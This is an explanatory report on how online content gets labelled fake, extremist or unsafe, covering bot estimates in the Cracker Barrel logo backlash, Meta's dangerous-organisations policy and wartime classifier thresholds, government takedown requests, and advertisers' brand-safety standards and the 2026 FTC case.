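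A platform can check its suspicions against private evidence, such as log-in records that show whether one device controls fifty accounts. An outside firm can usually see only public data.

### Four figures for one backlash

On 19 August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a simpler logo without its "old timer" character. Critics called the change "woke" and urged a boycott, and the company brought the old logo back. Several firms then estimated how much of the backlash was fake.

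| Estimate | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics, first day | 44.5% | 52,000 sampled posts on X from the first 24 hours |
| PeakMetrics, longer period | 24% | More than 2 million posts from 19 August to 5 September |
| Cyabra | 21% | Profiles in the conversation, with no period given |
| Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel | 32–37% | Critical activity |

PeakMetrics, which sells media monitoring, published both of its figures, but the first received more attention. Carter (2025) wrote in *The Scoop*, a column for public relations professionals, that "about half of that social media outcry was fake". The claim applies a figure for the first day to the whole episode and treats every post about the logo as outcry, though the sample may have included jokes, news reports and praise for the new design.

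PeakMetrics was looking for automation, which differs from fakery and from opposition to the logo, because a restaurant critic might schedule posts with software and a paid troll might type every word by hand. The firm first said the posts showed signs of "bot-like activity", then attributed the surge to "AI-driven bots" without explaining how it knew AI was involved. According to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*, the firm counted posts its system rated "likely" or higher to come from bots, so a stricter threshold would have given a lower figure.

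PeakMetrics flagged as automated 49% of the posts calling for a boycott. Gizmodo reports only about 1,000 such posts in the first 24 hours, so 49% is about 490 posts. PeakMetrics also says that 70% of boycott posts had identical phrasing, which it treats as a clear sign of templates. If both percentages describe the same posts, at least 21% of them repeated the phrasing without being flagged. Either the detector missed those bots or real people were copying a slogan.

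Cyabra, which sells detection of fake accounts, counted profiles instead of posts. Its published summary of the Cracker Barrel case doesn't name the platforms or explain how Cyabra decided that a profile was fake. It mentions that Cracker Barrel's shares fell by about 10.5% at the same time as the fake activity, but this doesn't show that the fake accounts caused the fall, because investors could have been reacting to real customers or to news coverage.

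Cyabra's 21% and PeakMetrics's 44.5% could both be correct. If 21 of every 100 profiles are fake and each posts three times as often as a real one, the fake profiles produce 63 posts for every 79 from real profiles, or 44% of the total. But Cyabra's figure would also be consistent with PeakMetrics's 24% if fake profiles posted only about 1.2 times as often as real ones, so it can't confirm either PeakMetrics figure.

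The consultants' 32 to 37% uses yet another base, which excludes people who defended the logo or merely discussed it. "Activity" might also include likes and reposts, which would give more weight to accounts that mostly like and repost. The figure is between the other estimates, but that is not evidence that it is the most accurate.

### When most flagged accounts are real

A detector can classify most accounts correctly and still give a badly misleading total. Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss a company and 5% of them are fake. If the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real accounts, it will flag 1,400 accounts, although only 500 are fake.

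| | Fake accounts | Real accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The vendor reports that 14% of the accounts are fake, nearly three times the true share. About two-thirds of the 1,400 flagged accounts, 950 in all, belong to real people. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of real accounts, the vendor would report 5.5%, and more than four in five of the flagged accounts would be fake.

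Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here the false positive rate is the share of real accounts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of fakes it catches. For the example, (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) gives the true 5%. Applied to Cyabra's 21%, with the same detection rate, the formula gives these results:

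| Assumed false positive rate | Implied share of fake profiles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 1% |

These rates are invented, and Cyabra's may be better than any of them. PeakMetrics's first-day figure is harder to attribute to detector error. Even if its detector wrongly flagged 20% of human posts and caught 90% of automated ones, about 35% of the posts would have been automated. At the same rates, its 24% figure for the longer period would fall to about 6%.

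The error rate may also be higher during a controversy than in ordinary conversation, because angry people post quickly and repeat each other. A vendor that tested its detector mainly on well-known spam networks and typical users might not notice this. Mannocci and colleagues cite evidence that bot detectors often fail to generalise even between datasets from the same platform.

### What a client gains, and what would test the claim

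A company under attack has good reasons to welcome a report that its critics are fake. Executives can tell investors that customers never really objected, defend the decision that caused the trouble, and ask a platform to remove some of the accounts. Journalists and managers may stop taking real customers who complained seriously. The vendor gains too, since a story about hidden bots advertises its service. PeakMetrics ended its analysis by telling brands that traditional monitoring tools "are no longer enough".

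None of this is evidence that the figures are biased. A client deciding whether to restore an old logo has a strong reason to want the truth, because it will lose money if it ignores real customers. PeakMetrics also published several findings that weaken a company's case for blaming bots. It said that accounts run by people started the campaign, that bots did not create the original dissatisfaction, and that the automated share was much lower over the longer period. It found no sign of a foreign government. Who pays an assessor matters, but a study with no commercial interest would need error rates just as much.

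Neither firm published error rates with its Cracker Barrel figures, and no independent test of either detector on those posts seems to be public. Cyabra advertises that the research company Gartner named it a "Market Shaper" in June 2026, but a market ranking doesn't show how often a product mistakes real people for fakes. Cyabra also reported finding coordinated inauthentic activity in all six competitive 2026 midterm races it analysed. That may be correct, but a detector with too many false positives could also report such activity in every race.

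A useful test would use accounts already identified as authentic or inauthentic from other evidence, such as a platform's log-in records. It would include many real activists, fans and angry customers, and the vendor would score the accounts without knowing which were which. The testers would publish the rates of false positives and false negatives for each kind of crowd, at every threshold the vendor uses.

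Testers would still have to choose a definition of "fake". If they used networks that Facebook had removed for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), and treated everything it had left up as authentic, they would be measuring how often the detector agrees with Facebook. Flagging the 14 Daily Wire pages would then count as a false positive, although the Daily Wire has admitted that it secretly owned 13 of them.

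## How do government requests and crises move the line for "extremist"?

Facebook's rules on "inauthentic" accounts describe conduct, but for extremist content, platforms rely more on lists of dangerous groups and people, with rules about what users may say about them. A moderator who sees a post about a listed group doesn't have to decide whether the group is extremist, because whoever compiled the list has already decided.

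Governments influence this system as requesters, not customers. Platforms copy names from official lists, and officials ask them to remove particular posts. In a crisis, a company may also start removing posts on weaker evidence, even without a request.

### A list and a rule about praise

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy divides the groups it bans into two tiers. Tier 1 covers terrorist groups, hate groups and criminal organisations. Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight soldiers without deliberately targeting civilians. Users may not "glorify" a group in either tier, which means justifying its violence, celebrating that violence as an achievement, or saying they would like to join. One of Meta's examples is "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir", but a military analyst might write much the same sentence as a forecast. Meta allows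 news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation, but removes posts if the user's intention is unclear.

Meta has its own definition of a terrorist organisation, but Tier 1 of its list also includes groups and people the US government has designated as terrorists. Under Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* (2024), a group can't come off Meta's list while it remains on one of the American lists, even if it has given up violence. The US government can therefore affect what Meta removes without sending it a request.

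Users cannot easily check who is on Meta's list. The Intercept published a leaked copy in 2021, but Meta was still refusing to publish the list two years later (The Intercept, 2023). Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told The Intercept in 2021 that Facebook put users in a nearly impossible position by restricting what they could post about dangerous groups without naming the groups.

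Meta's policy used to ban "praise" of listed groups. Meta later decided that its definition of praise was too broad, narrowed it to glorification, and allowed more posts about elections, peace agreements and human rights. A critic quoted by The Intercept thought "glorification" was just as vague. The change matters most where a listed group governs. BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to review its conduct in Israel and the Palestinian territories, noted in 2022 that Hamas ran Gaza and that the policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government. A user who posted thanks to Hamas officials for mending a water main could have broken the rule. The current definition of glorification would not cover that post, but Meta may still remove positive references to a Tier 1 group if the user's intent is unclear.

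Meta also treated the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as a violation when people used it for someone on the list. The Oversight Board called this overbroad, because the word has several meanings and people often use it without expressing approval.

### A database that companies share

Platforms share some of their decisions through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash with a label, and other members can search their own services for copies. At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes, made from some 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT (2025). GIFCT had 33 members at the time, and its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven more that joined in 2025, including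 TikTok and Anthropic.

GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 definitions from countries and international bodies, and explains that GIFCT relies on no single one. Like Meta, the companies that set up the database started from a list instead of a definition, but they chose the UN Security Council's sanctions list because they could all agree on it. Nearly all the early hashes therefore came from content by al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and other UN-listed groups. Manifestos by far-right attackers did not qualify, as GIFCT (2021) acknowledged. An article published by GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic network, argued that the UN list had biased the database by neglecting violent extremists who fell outside the UN's idea of terrorism.

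GIFCT expanded its criteria after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. After a review in 2021, it expanded them again to include manifestos and branded propaganda. About 91% of the hashes now have a label for the type of content. Of these, 76% are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 17% as graphic violence, 5% as recruitment or instruction, and 2% as imminent threats. The most common label, glorifying terrorist acts, is probably also the one people would dispute most. Members can record whether they agree with a label, but they had done so for only about 2% of hashes. Nearly all of that feedback was positive, but it is weak evidence of whether members agree with the labels on the other 98%.

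Each company decides what to do when content matches a hash. But a small company that removed every match would be enforcing the judgement of whichever member added the hash. A hash identifies the footage, not the caption, so a clip can match whether a recruiter or a reporter uploaded it.

### A blocked mosque and a missing classifier

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. The Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem is one of the holiest places in Islam. BSR found that an outsourced Meta worker had added the hashtag to a blocklist while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. BSR attributed the mistake to poor oversight at Meta, not to a US government request.

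BSR's review compared how Meta enforced its rules in Arabic and in Hebrew that month. People often call the review an audit, though BSR says it should not be considered one. Relative to the number of speakers, Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic. It also seems to have missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

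BSR found unintentional bias, but no evidence that Meta or its employees intended to favour either side. Some of the bias came from the lists. American designations focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim, so a policy built on them affects Palestinians and other Arabic speakers more. BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. Meta had trained them on the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom did not understand the dialect or its context, and the classifiers probably learned to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

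Nobody knew how much of the content in each language broke the rules, so a higher rate of removals in Arabic could partly reflect more violations. BSR's finding about wrongful removals is stronger because BSR also examined individual cases, but it didn't publish the rates because it considered Meta's data too unreliable.

Meta has since acted on one of the suspected causes. A progress report by Meta (2025) describes a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. The system launched in November 2024, a year into the next war.

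### Lower cut-offs in October 2023

Meta immediately designated the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 a terrorist attack, so praising it became a violation. Meta also lowered the scores at which its automated systems acted. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) reported that managers tightened Instagram's filters as hateful comments from the region surged. The comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Journal's report, the cut-off for hiding a comment fell from 80% to 40% in the region, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories.

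An invented example shows what such a change can do. Of 10,000 comments, 100 score above 80%, and 90 of those break the rules. Another 300 score between 40% and 80%, and 150 of those break the rules. Another 600 score between 25% and 40%, and 180 of those break the rules.

| Cut-off | Comments hidden | Correctly hidden | Wrongly hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
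| 40% | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 420 | 580 | 42% |

The first reduction hides one more harmless comment for each additional violation it catches. The second hides 420 more harmless comments to catch 180 more violations, or more than two for each.

If another 80 violating comments score below 25%, bringing the total to 500, the share of violations that Meta catches rises from 18% to 48% and then to 84% as it lowers the threshold, which is a large gain if the comments are threats. But the chance that Meta hides a harmless comment also rises, from about 1 in 950 to 1 in 59 and then to 1 in 16.

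A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower cut-off there to match its results elsewhere. This makes sense if Meta wanted users everywhere to see a similar number of violating comments, but it makes a harmless comment from Ramallah more likely to disappear than an equally harmless one from Tel Aviv. Meta could try to equalise the cut-off, the number of violations left visible, or the risk to harmless comments, but it will rarely manage all three when violations are more common in one place than another. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world. In an internal forum for Muslim employees, one person wrote that what the company said and what it did "seem completely opposed".

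The explanation also depends on how Meta counted violations. Its automated tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect, so if managers relied on those tools to compare regions, some of the apparent violations would have been false alarms. A sample labelled by speakers of the dialect would have been better evidence. Neither news report says which method Meta used.

Neither report suggests that a government asked for the lower cut-offs, though the European Union formally asked Meta that month what it was doing to limit the spread of illegal content. Such enquiries give a company reason to fear leaving too much online, but that doesn't show that this one caused the change.

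### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board confirmed in December 2023 that Meta had lowered its thresholds, but gave no figures. According to the Board's summary of its two decisions, the change affected four policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. It applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The policy on dangerous organisations was not one of the four. So in October 2023 Meta extended its rules on extremism by designating the attack, and lowered the thresholds for related labels such as "hate speech".

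The first decision, the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, concerned an Instagram video from November that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack. Meta's systems removed the video under its graphic content rule, which bans most footage of visible internal organs. Software also rejected the user's appeal, so no person had looked at the video before the Board chose the case. Meta then said it could not tell whether the video showed organs, and that it should have left the post up with a warning screen either way because the user was raising awareness.

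The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But Meta's classifiers had rejected the appeal with "a high confidence level", so Meta might have removed the post under the old threshold too. There is stronger evidence that the lack of human review was a cause.

The other decision concerned a Facebook video from 7 October of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta at first banned all footage that showed identifiable victims at the moment of the attack, and the Board agreed with that default because it protected hostages' safety and dignity. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow hostage videos that condemned the kidnapping or raised awareness, but only from accounts on a list of mostly prominent users. It extended the permission to everyone on 16 November.

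The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it objected to removing posts that documented possible war crimes and to hiding the restored videos from recommendations. Meta had reduced some of the damage by not counting certain automatic removals against users' accounts. By 11 December, more than two months after the attack, Meta had still not returned the thresholds to their earlier levels.

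Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 examples from October and November 2023 of what it judged to be unjustified suppression, mostly on Facebook and Instagram. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestine. The organisation had asked the public for examples in English, Arabic and Hebrew, and it warns that they may not reflect the overall pattern. The examples show that wrongful removals happened in many countries, but neither they nor the two cases above show how often such mistakes affected each side.

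### How a takedown request becomes a training label

A lower threshold changes what happens to a post with a given score. A takedown request can eventually change the scores themselves.

Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts*, published in April 2025, uses leaked internal data and whistleblowers' accounts to describe how Meta handles government takedown requests. An official sends Meta links to posts through a priority channel. A human moderator usually reviews each post. If the moderator decides it breaks a rule, Meta removes it and feeds the decision back into its AI system, where the post can serve as an example of a violation such as support for terrorism. A model trained on that example may give similar posts higher scores, including posts by people no government has reported.

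The whistleblowers said Meta made an exception for Israel by skipping human review before removing the posts Israel reported, while still using the decisions as training data. If so, the label recorded an Israeli official's judgement that nobody at Meta had checked. An engineer who later looked at the dataset would see a post marked as a violation and might be unable to tell where the label came from.

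According to the leaked data, Meta complied with 94% of Israel's requests after 7 October 2023 and removed over 90,000 posts, taking 30 seconds on average. About 95% of the requests cited terrorism or violence and incitement. The requests linked to 15 posts each on average and all contained the same complaint, which described the October attack but not what was wrong with the individual posts.

Drop Site also estimates that Meta removed, banned or suppressed an additional 38.8 million posts from late 2023 onwards as it expanded its automated enforcement. It presents both figures as parts of one Israeli campaign, but the data it published doesn't show that the requests caused the larger figure. A surge of violent posts and lower thresholds would also have increased removals. The 90,000 requested removals equal about 0.2% of the 38.8 million. As training examples, they could still have a large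 effect on how a model scores Arabic posts about the war, where Meta may have had few other examples, and very little effect on other scores. Meta could measure the effect by training the same model with and without the requested removals and comparing the scores.

Meta (2025) strongly disagreed with the allegations, especially those of bias among its staff. It said it did not take content down "simply because someone tells us to", but checked posts against its own policies and then, if they did not break any, against the law and its human rights commitments. If "check" means that a person looked, this reply contradicts the claim that nobody reviewed the requests. The reply does not address whether the decisions became training data.

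### What 94% compliance can mean

A high compliance rate might mean that Israel's reports were accurate. Officials who have filed requests for years know Meta's rules well, and they may report only the clearest violations. If 940 of 1,000 reported posts broke the rules and Meta removed exactly those, its compliance rate would be 94%. But the rate would also be 94% if only 600 broke the rules and Meta's reviewers approved almost every request. In that case, at least 340 removals would be wrong.

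The identical complaints and the 30-second average suggest that Meta did not study each post closely. They are weaker evidence that the posts were innocent, because a moderator can recognise a beheading video in seconds and software can match a known clip even faster. The best test would be for independent reviewers who speak the right dialects to judge a random sample of the reported posts, mixed with similar unreported posts, without knowing which had been reported.

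Even accurate requests can bias a classifier. Supporters of two sides might each publish 1,000 posts that break the rules. If a government reports 900 posts from one side and nobody reports the other side's, every removal will be correct, but the classifier will get 900 new examples of one side's violations and none of the other's. It will then probably become better at catching the first side's violations.

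Whether a request is accurate also depends on whom Meta lists. Drop Site reports that Meta's policy director for Israel, a former adviser to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, told colleagues to look for posts about Ghassan Kanafani. Kanafani, a Palestinian novelist and spokesman for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, died in a car bombing in 1972, more than 25 years before the group was designated as terrorist. A reader who posts his portrait without a caption could break Meta's rule on unclear references to a listed group's prominent members, and a request to remove the post would then be correct. BSR had advised Meta in 2022 to review its practice of listing dead historical figures.

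### Requests during the Iran war

In June 2026, The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* reported that Israel had sent Meta new requests, this time about the war with Iran. Israel wanted Meta to remove posts that mourned Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, supported Iran's retaliation, or showed where missiles had landed. Meta agreed in some cases, but the records did not make clear on what grounds. In some requests, Israel cited only Meta's own rules and did not claim that the post was illegal. These requests also reused the text about the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Intercept quotes evelyn douek, who thought this suggested that Israeli officials did not expect careful review.

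Meta lists Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as a dangerous organisation, so a user who celebrates one of its missile launches may break Meta's rule on such organisations, while celebrating an American or Israeli air strike does not break that rule. The Guard Corps is part of the Iranian state and so falls outside Meta's own definition of a terrorist organisation, which covers only non-state actors, but the United States has designated it as one. Meta has long said that American law requires it to remove some content about designated groups. Legal scholars told The Intercept that sanctions law deals with material support and gives little basis for deleting political speech.

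Meta's spokesperson said that anyone could report posts, and that the company applied its policies to them regardless of who reported them. He called it "wrong and irresponsible" to suggest that the requests were improper. Meta did not say how many requests it had granted.

One unnamed source said that Israel also wanted a blanket rule restricting images of war damage on its territory, similar to the military censorship of its news media, and that Meta had so far declined. If the source is right, Israel could get individual posts removed under existing rules but had not persuaded Meta to add this one. The refusal counts against the idea that Meta does whatever Israel asks, but it doesn't show that Meta reviewed the individual requests carefully, because a rule for billions of users would have been far more visible than the removal of a few posts.

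### Other governments

In Drop Site's data, about 95% of Brazil's requests and 63% of Malaysia's were for posts from their own countries, compared with 1.3% of Israel's. Some difference is expected, because Israel was fighting armed groups outside its borders. But the largest shares of the posts Israel reported came from Egypt (21%) and Jordan (17%), two countries it was not at war with.

A case in India more closely resembles the claims about Meta's staff. The Intercept notes that Facebook's head of policy there resigned in 2020 after reports that she had lobbied for enforcement that favoured the ruling Hindu nationalist party. A government with a sympathetic contact inside a company may not need to file a formal request. France's tips about the Russian campaign in Africa also reached Facebook informally.

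Outsiders can't properly compare governments' requests to Meta, because the requests arrive by two routes and Meta publishes figures for only one. In a statement about Ethiopia, Meta said that governments may ask it to restrict posts they believe break local law, and its transparency reports cover those requests. When an official instead reports a post for breaking Meta's own rules, Meta counts the removal only in its general enforcement totals. BSR recommended in 2022 that Meta count such reports separately, and in December 2025 Meta was still working on a way to do so.

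## How did advertisers come to shape what counts as unsafe content?

An official who dislikes a post has to persuade the platform to remove it, but an advertiser can refuse to pay for the space beside it without having it removed. The industry uses the term "brand safety" for keeping adverts away from material that could damage a company's reputation. In April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused large advertising agencies of colluding over brand safety. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) distinguishes it from "brand suitability". Brand safety concerns material that hardly any company wants its adverts beside, such as a site that recruits terrorists. Brand suitability depends on the company, so an airline may want to avoid news of a plane crash that would not bother a clothing brand.

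### From a list of topics to a missing advert

Advertisers rarely pick websites one by one. Their agencies use software that bids for each ad space within milliseconds as a page loads. An average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to an industry figure in NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). NewsGuard rates news sites and filed the complaint in its lawsuit against the FTC.

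Suppose an airline tells its agency to keep its adverts off pages about plane crashes. The agency uses a vendor that classifies web pages, and the vendor's nearest category is "accidents and disasters". The vendor's model gives a page about a new runway safety system a score of 0.7 for that category. The airline has accepted the vendor's default threshold of 0.6, so the software does not bid for the advertising space, and another company's advert appears there. The airline will also miss pages about floods and train derailments, because the vendor wrote the category to suit hundreds of customers.

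Agencies also keep exclusion lists of publishers they will not buy advertising space from, and inclusion lists of those they will. A site on an exclusion list loses the agency's adverts on every page, including harmless ones such as the weather forecast.

Older tools kept ads off any page that contained certain words. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) cites a 2020 industry report, which estimated that such over-cautious blocking cost American news publishers $2.8 billion, compared with the $12 billion they earned from digital advertising in 2019. AI classifiers are now common, but vendors still disagree. The paper examines three of the largest, DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle, and calls for common standards.

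A common standard can mean that advertisers share definitions or that they share a decision to block, and shared blocking costs publishers far more. For example, suppose ten advertisers are willing to pay $1, $2 and so on up to $10 per thousand views to appear beside an article about abortion, and the highest bidder gets the space. If the top three each decide independently not to bid, the publisher still gets $7 per thousand views. If all ten follow a common rule against such articles, the publisher gets nothing.

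### YouTube after 2017

In 2017 some advertisers threatened to leave YouTube after they found their adverts on videos that encouraged terrorism and hatred. YouTube, which shares advertising revenue with the people who make its videos, changed its rules and took adverts off videos across the site. Creators call this loss of adverts demonetisation. YouTube's *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained* describes automated systems that assess single videos and whole channels at several stages. Many creators believed that YouTube now favoured clips from traditional media, which advertisers found more predictable. Some who made videos about disadvantaged groups complained that the software wrongly classified their subjects as unsafe.

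Demonetisation is difficult to measure from outside because YouTube does not publish its decisions and shows adverts partly at random. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022), one of the largest audits, found that YouTube seldom demonetised a video after it had become public. This finding does not cover decisions YouTube made before a video appeared. Channel size made a difference, and smaller channels grew much more slowly after losing adverts. The subject of the video also mattered, but in ways the researchers could not explain.

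The evidence is clearer for one lawful subject, conspiracy theories. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) used software to visit conspiracy videos an average of 11 times each and found no adverts on 82% of them. On ordinary videos, adverts appeared on about half of all visits. Chance explains little of the difference. Conspiracy videos that did carry adverts showed them on about one visit in five, and at that rate 11 visits would miss every advert only about 9% of the time (0.8^11).

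Some of the creators may have switched adverts off, or had channels that did not qualify for them. But 182 channels carried adverts on some videos and none on others, even after 30 or more visits. Those channels evidently qualified, so YouTube had probably judged the individual videos. The researchers considered this pattern consistent with YouTube's published policies. For subjects other than conspiracy theories, most of the evidence that YouTube penalises a topic still comes from creators' own reports.

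### A floor for the whole industry

YouTube's rules covered one platform. In April 2018 the six largest agency groups, WPP, Publicis, Dentsu, Omnicom, Interpublic (IPG) and Havas, set up the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their American trade association. That September the bureau published two documents. The Brand Safety Floor listed several categories, such as online piracy and spam, and described the content in each that was "not appropriate for any advertising support". The Brand Suitability Framework used the same categories but sorted content into low, medium and high risk, and let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept.

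The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) took over much of this work. The World Federation of Advertisers founded it in 2019 and admitted agencies and platforms as well as advertisers. GARM published its own version of the floor in 2020 and added "misinformation" to it in June 2022.

The agencies gave practical reasons for a shared standard. A WPP manager wanted a "concrete, universal understanding" of what was never appropriate, and a Publicis executive wanted consistent policies across all their partners. Before 2018, each agency used its own vocabulary for harmful content, so a platform might have had to satisfy six definitions of the same word. These statements became public partly through the FTC, which chose them to support its case.

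Piracy was easy to agree on, but the floor also had a category called "Debated Sensitive Social Issues", which ruled out "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful treatment" of them. People who disagree about abortion will often disagree about which articles on it are irresponsible. In 2020 the bureau circulated proposals that mentioned gun control, immigration reform, universal healthcare and "ProLife/ProChoice". The FTC describes the proposals as an attempt to withhold money from disfavoured viewpoints. But the last item includes both sides, so the list is better evidence that the agencies were nervous about certain subjects than that they favoured one side.

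The FTC's evidence about Breitbart, a conservative news site, is more troubling for GARM. In November 2021 GARM's leader suggested extending the definition of misinformation to "willfully misleading" content, and told a WPP executive that someone had cited Breitbart's selective use of facts as an example. The FTC alleges that he made the suggestion to deny Breitbart revenue. The message shows that people discussed the rule with a particular publisher in mind, but not whether they would have applied it to a left-wing site that did the same.

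GARM closed in August 2024, a month after a critical report by the House Judiciary Committee. Four days later, according to the FTC, WPP told business partners that it would keep following GARM's standards.

### Ratings for whole sites

Two journalists, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, founded NewsGuard in 2018 to help readers decide which news sites to trust. Its analysts judge each site on nine published criteria, including whether it repeatedly publishes false claims, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, and the maximum score is 100. NewsGuard lets sites respond before it publishes a rating, and it explains each score in writing.

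NewsGuard also sells its ratings to advertisers, and says they often don't know what they are funding. It reported that in 2019 the insurance company GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, which the Russian government controls.

Publishing the criteria lets a site challenge its score, but the score still depends on value judgements. Two editors could accept all nine criteria and still disagree about whether a hidden owner matters more than an uncorrected error. In March 2025 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, and ruled that the statements it objected to were opinions, according to NewsGuard.

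Conservatives have complained of bias too. NewsGuard answers that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Washington Examiner higher than the liberal Daily Beast. These comparisons show that NewsGuard does not automatically mark down conservative sites, but NewsGuard chose the pairs itself, so they can't rule out a smaller bias across thousands of sites. A better test would have raters of different politics score the same articles without knowing who published them.

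The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) also rates news sites for advertisers, but it widened "disinformation" from false statements to "adversarial narratives", which can mislead through the choice and framing of true statements. A site might accurately report every crime by an immigrant and ignore crimes by everyone else. GDI argued that checking claims one at a time misses this kind of manipulation. The FTC, which calls GDI an activist group, says GDI's founders blamed disinformation for the 2016 US election result and Brexit, and thought they could fight it by targeting publishers' advertisers.

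The wider definition catches some real deception but is much harder to apply consistently. An assessor can look up whether a crime took place, but needs a view of what balanced coverage would be to decide that a selection of crime stories is "adversarial". Nearly every newspaper with a strong editorial line selects its stories.

### What the FTC alleged and what the agencies agreed

On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The companies settled, and the FTC filed the agreed orders the same day. A judge later approved all three, the FTC reports, so no court tried the allegations. The table compares the complaint with the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026) for WPP. The other two orders are materially identical, according to the law firm Proskauer.

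| | What the FTC alleged | What WPP agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with rivals | The six agencies adopted a common floor instead of competing on brand safety | To make no agreement with other agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or political commentary |
| Lists of sites | The floor reduced many conservative publishers' revenue | To stop choosing publishers by their politics, the truth of their reporting, outside standards of journalism or diversity policies, unless a client expressly directs it |
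| Lawfulness | The agreement broke competition law | WPP neither admits nor denies this |
| Risk of repetition | The agencies could easily revive the agreement | An order lasting ten years, with a monitor for the first five |

The FTC's evidence that the agencies worked together is substantial. An executive at their trade association said publicly that on brand safety, agencies "have to put competition aside". GARM's leader sent the agencies a joke from the film *Fight Club* about not discussing Fight Club. It is less clear whether the agencies had agreed to obey the floor or only to publish it. WPP wrote in 2020 that the industry must continue to observe the floor, which supports the FTC. But the agencies also had to please their clients, many of whom may have wanted something like the floor anyway.

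The FTC gave much weaker evidence about lost revenue. It alleged "dramatic declines" in advertising sales at conservative publishers that the industry had identified as sources of misinformation, but its complaint gave no figures. It reported that the six agencies handled $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings in 2023, or 52%. Even if all six had followed the floor perfectly, about half of the spending would have come through other buyers. To show how much the floor cost these publishers, someone would need to compare their revenue with that of similar sites whose content stayed above it.

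The April case extended terms the FTC had already imposed on Omnicom as a condition of buying IPG for $13.5 billion. A June 2025 draft of the FTC's order on that purchase dealt with publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, complained that the draft would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. The final September version also covered diversity policies and outside standards of journalism, according to PPC Land. The FTC (2025) said it had changed the order in response to public comments. NewsGuard says the only comments asking for such a change came from Newsmax and groups that Newsmax funds.

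Havas was the last of the six. The FTC filed its case and the *[Proposed] Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026) on 30 June, and says the court has since approved the order.

### When the client has to ask

All these orders contain an exception for clients. WPP may use a list based on politics or on a site's accuracy if an advertiser, or someone acting for it, expressly directs it to. It may also discuss the choice with that advertiser, but it may not offer one client's political list to another. An advertiser can therefore still choose such a rule for its own adverts, but its agency can no longer supply the rule as the default.

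Defaults have a large effect when most customers never change them. Suppose an agency has 100 clients, and 60 of them would prefer to avoid a site that publishes false health claims. If the agency excludes the site by default, all 100 avoid it, including the 40 that don't mind it. If clients have to ask for the exclusion and only 15 of the 60 do, the other 45 will fund a site they would rather avoid.

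The exception shifts the power to define "unsafe" from an industry body to individual advertisers. A large company can employ people to write a list, or buy NewsGuard's ratings and tell its agency to apply them. A small one probably can't, and may accept whatever sites remain. Vendors also keep some power over the definition, because WPP can keep working with a technology platform that sets its own policies independently.

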